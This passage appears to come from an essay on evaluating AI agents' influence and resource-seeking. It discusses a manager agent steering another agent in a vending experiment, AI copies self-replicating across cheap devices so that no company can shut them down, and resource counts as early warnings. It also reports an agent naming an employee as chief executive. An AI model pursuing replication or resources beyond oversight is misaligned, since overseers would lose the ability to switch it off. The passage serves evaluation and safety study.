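With these amounts, Cash's influence on discounts alone looks large, but the total given away falls by only 22 percent. An evaluator who treated discounts as the only change sought would greatly overrate the manager's influence.

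Cash might not have caused even the 80 percent, because Anthropic was also changing Claudius's tools and instructions. A better test would switch Cash on and off in randomly chosen weeks and keep everything else the same. The weeks might still affect each other, since customers could save their requests for a week without a manager.

Anthropic could easily have reversed Cash's influence over Claudius, because it controlled both agents and could rewrite their instructions or switch either one off. When Claudius named an employee as chief executive, Anthropic's staff stepped in and gave the job back to Cash.

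### Resource counts as early warnings

The main objection to relational evaluations is that an evaluator who waits to measure lasting control may get the result too late for anyone to stop the harm. AISI wants early warning systems partly because autonomous replication could be especially hard to reverse. Zhou and Freeman expect that copies spread across many cheap devices would be difficult to shut down, because no single company could switch them all off. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

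This is a good reason to keep counting resources. Relational tests in a closed environment can also give some warning, but they take longer and cover only the targets that evaluators think of. A rise in an agent's ability to earn money or rent computers is worth investigating before anyone knows how the agent would use them, because the harm from a missed warning could far outweigh the few weeks of extra testing that a false alarm may cause.

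To interpret the warning, an evaluator has to ask what the agent could do with the resource. GPT-6 Astra made a profit of about $15,000 in its simulated year of running a vending machine. If one advanced AI chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, renting it for a full year costs about $22,000, so the profit would not cover a single chip. An agent that could run a hundred such machines equally well could rent 68 chips for the year.
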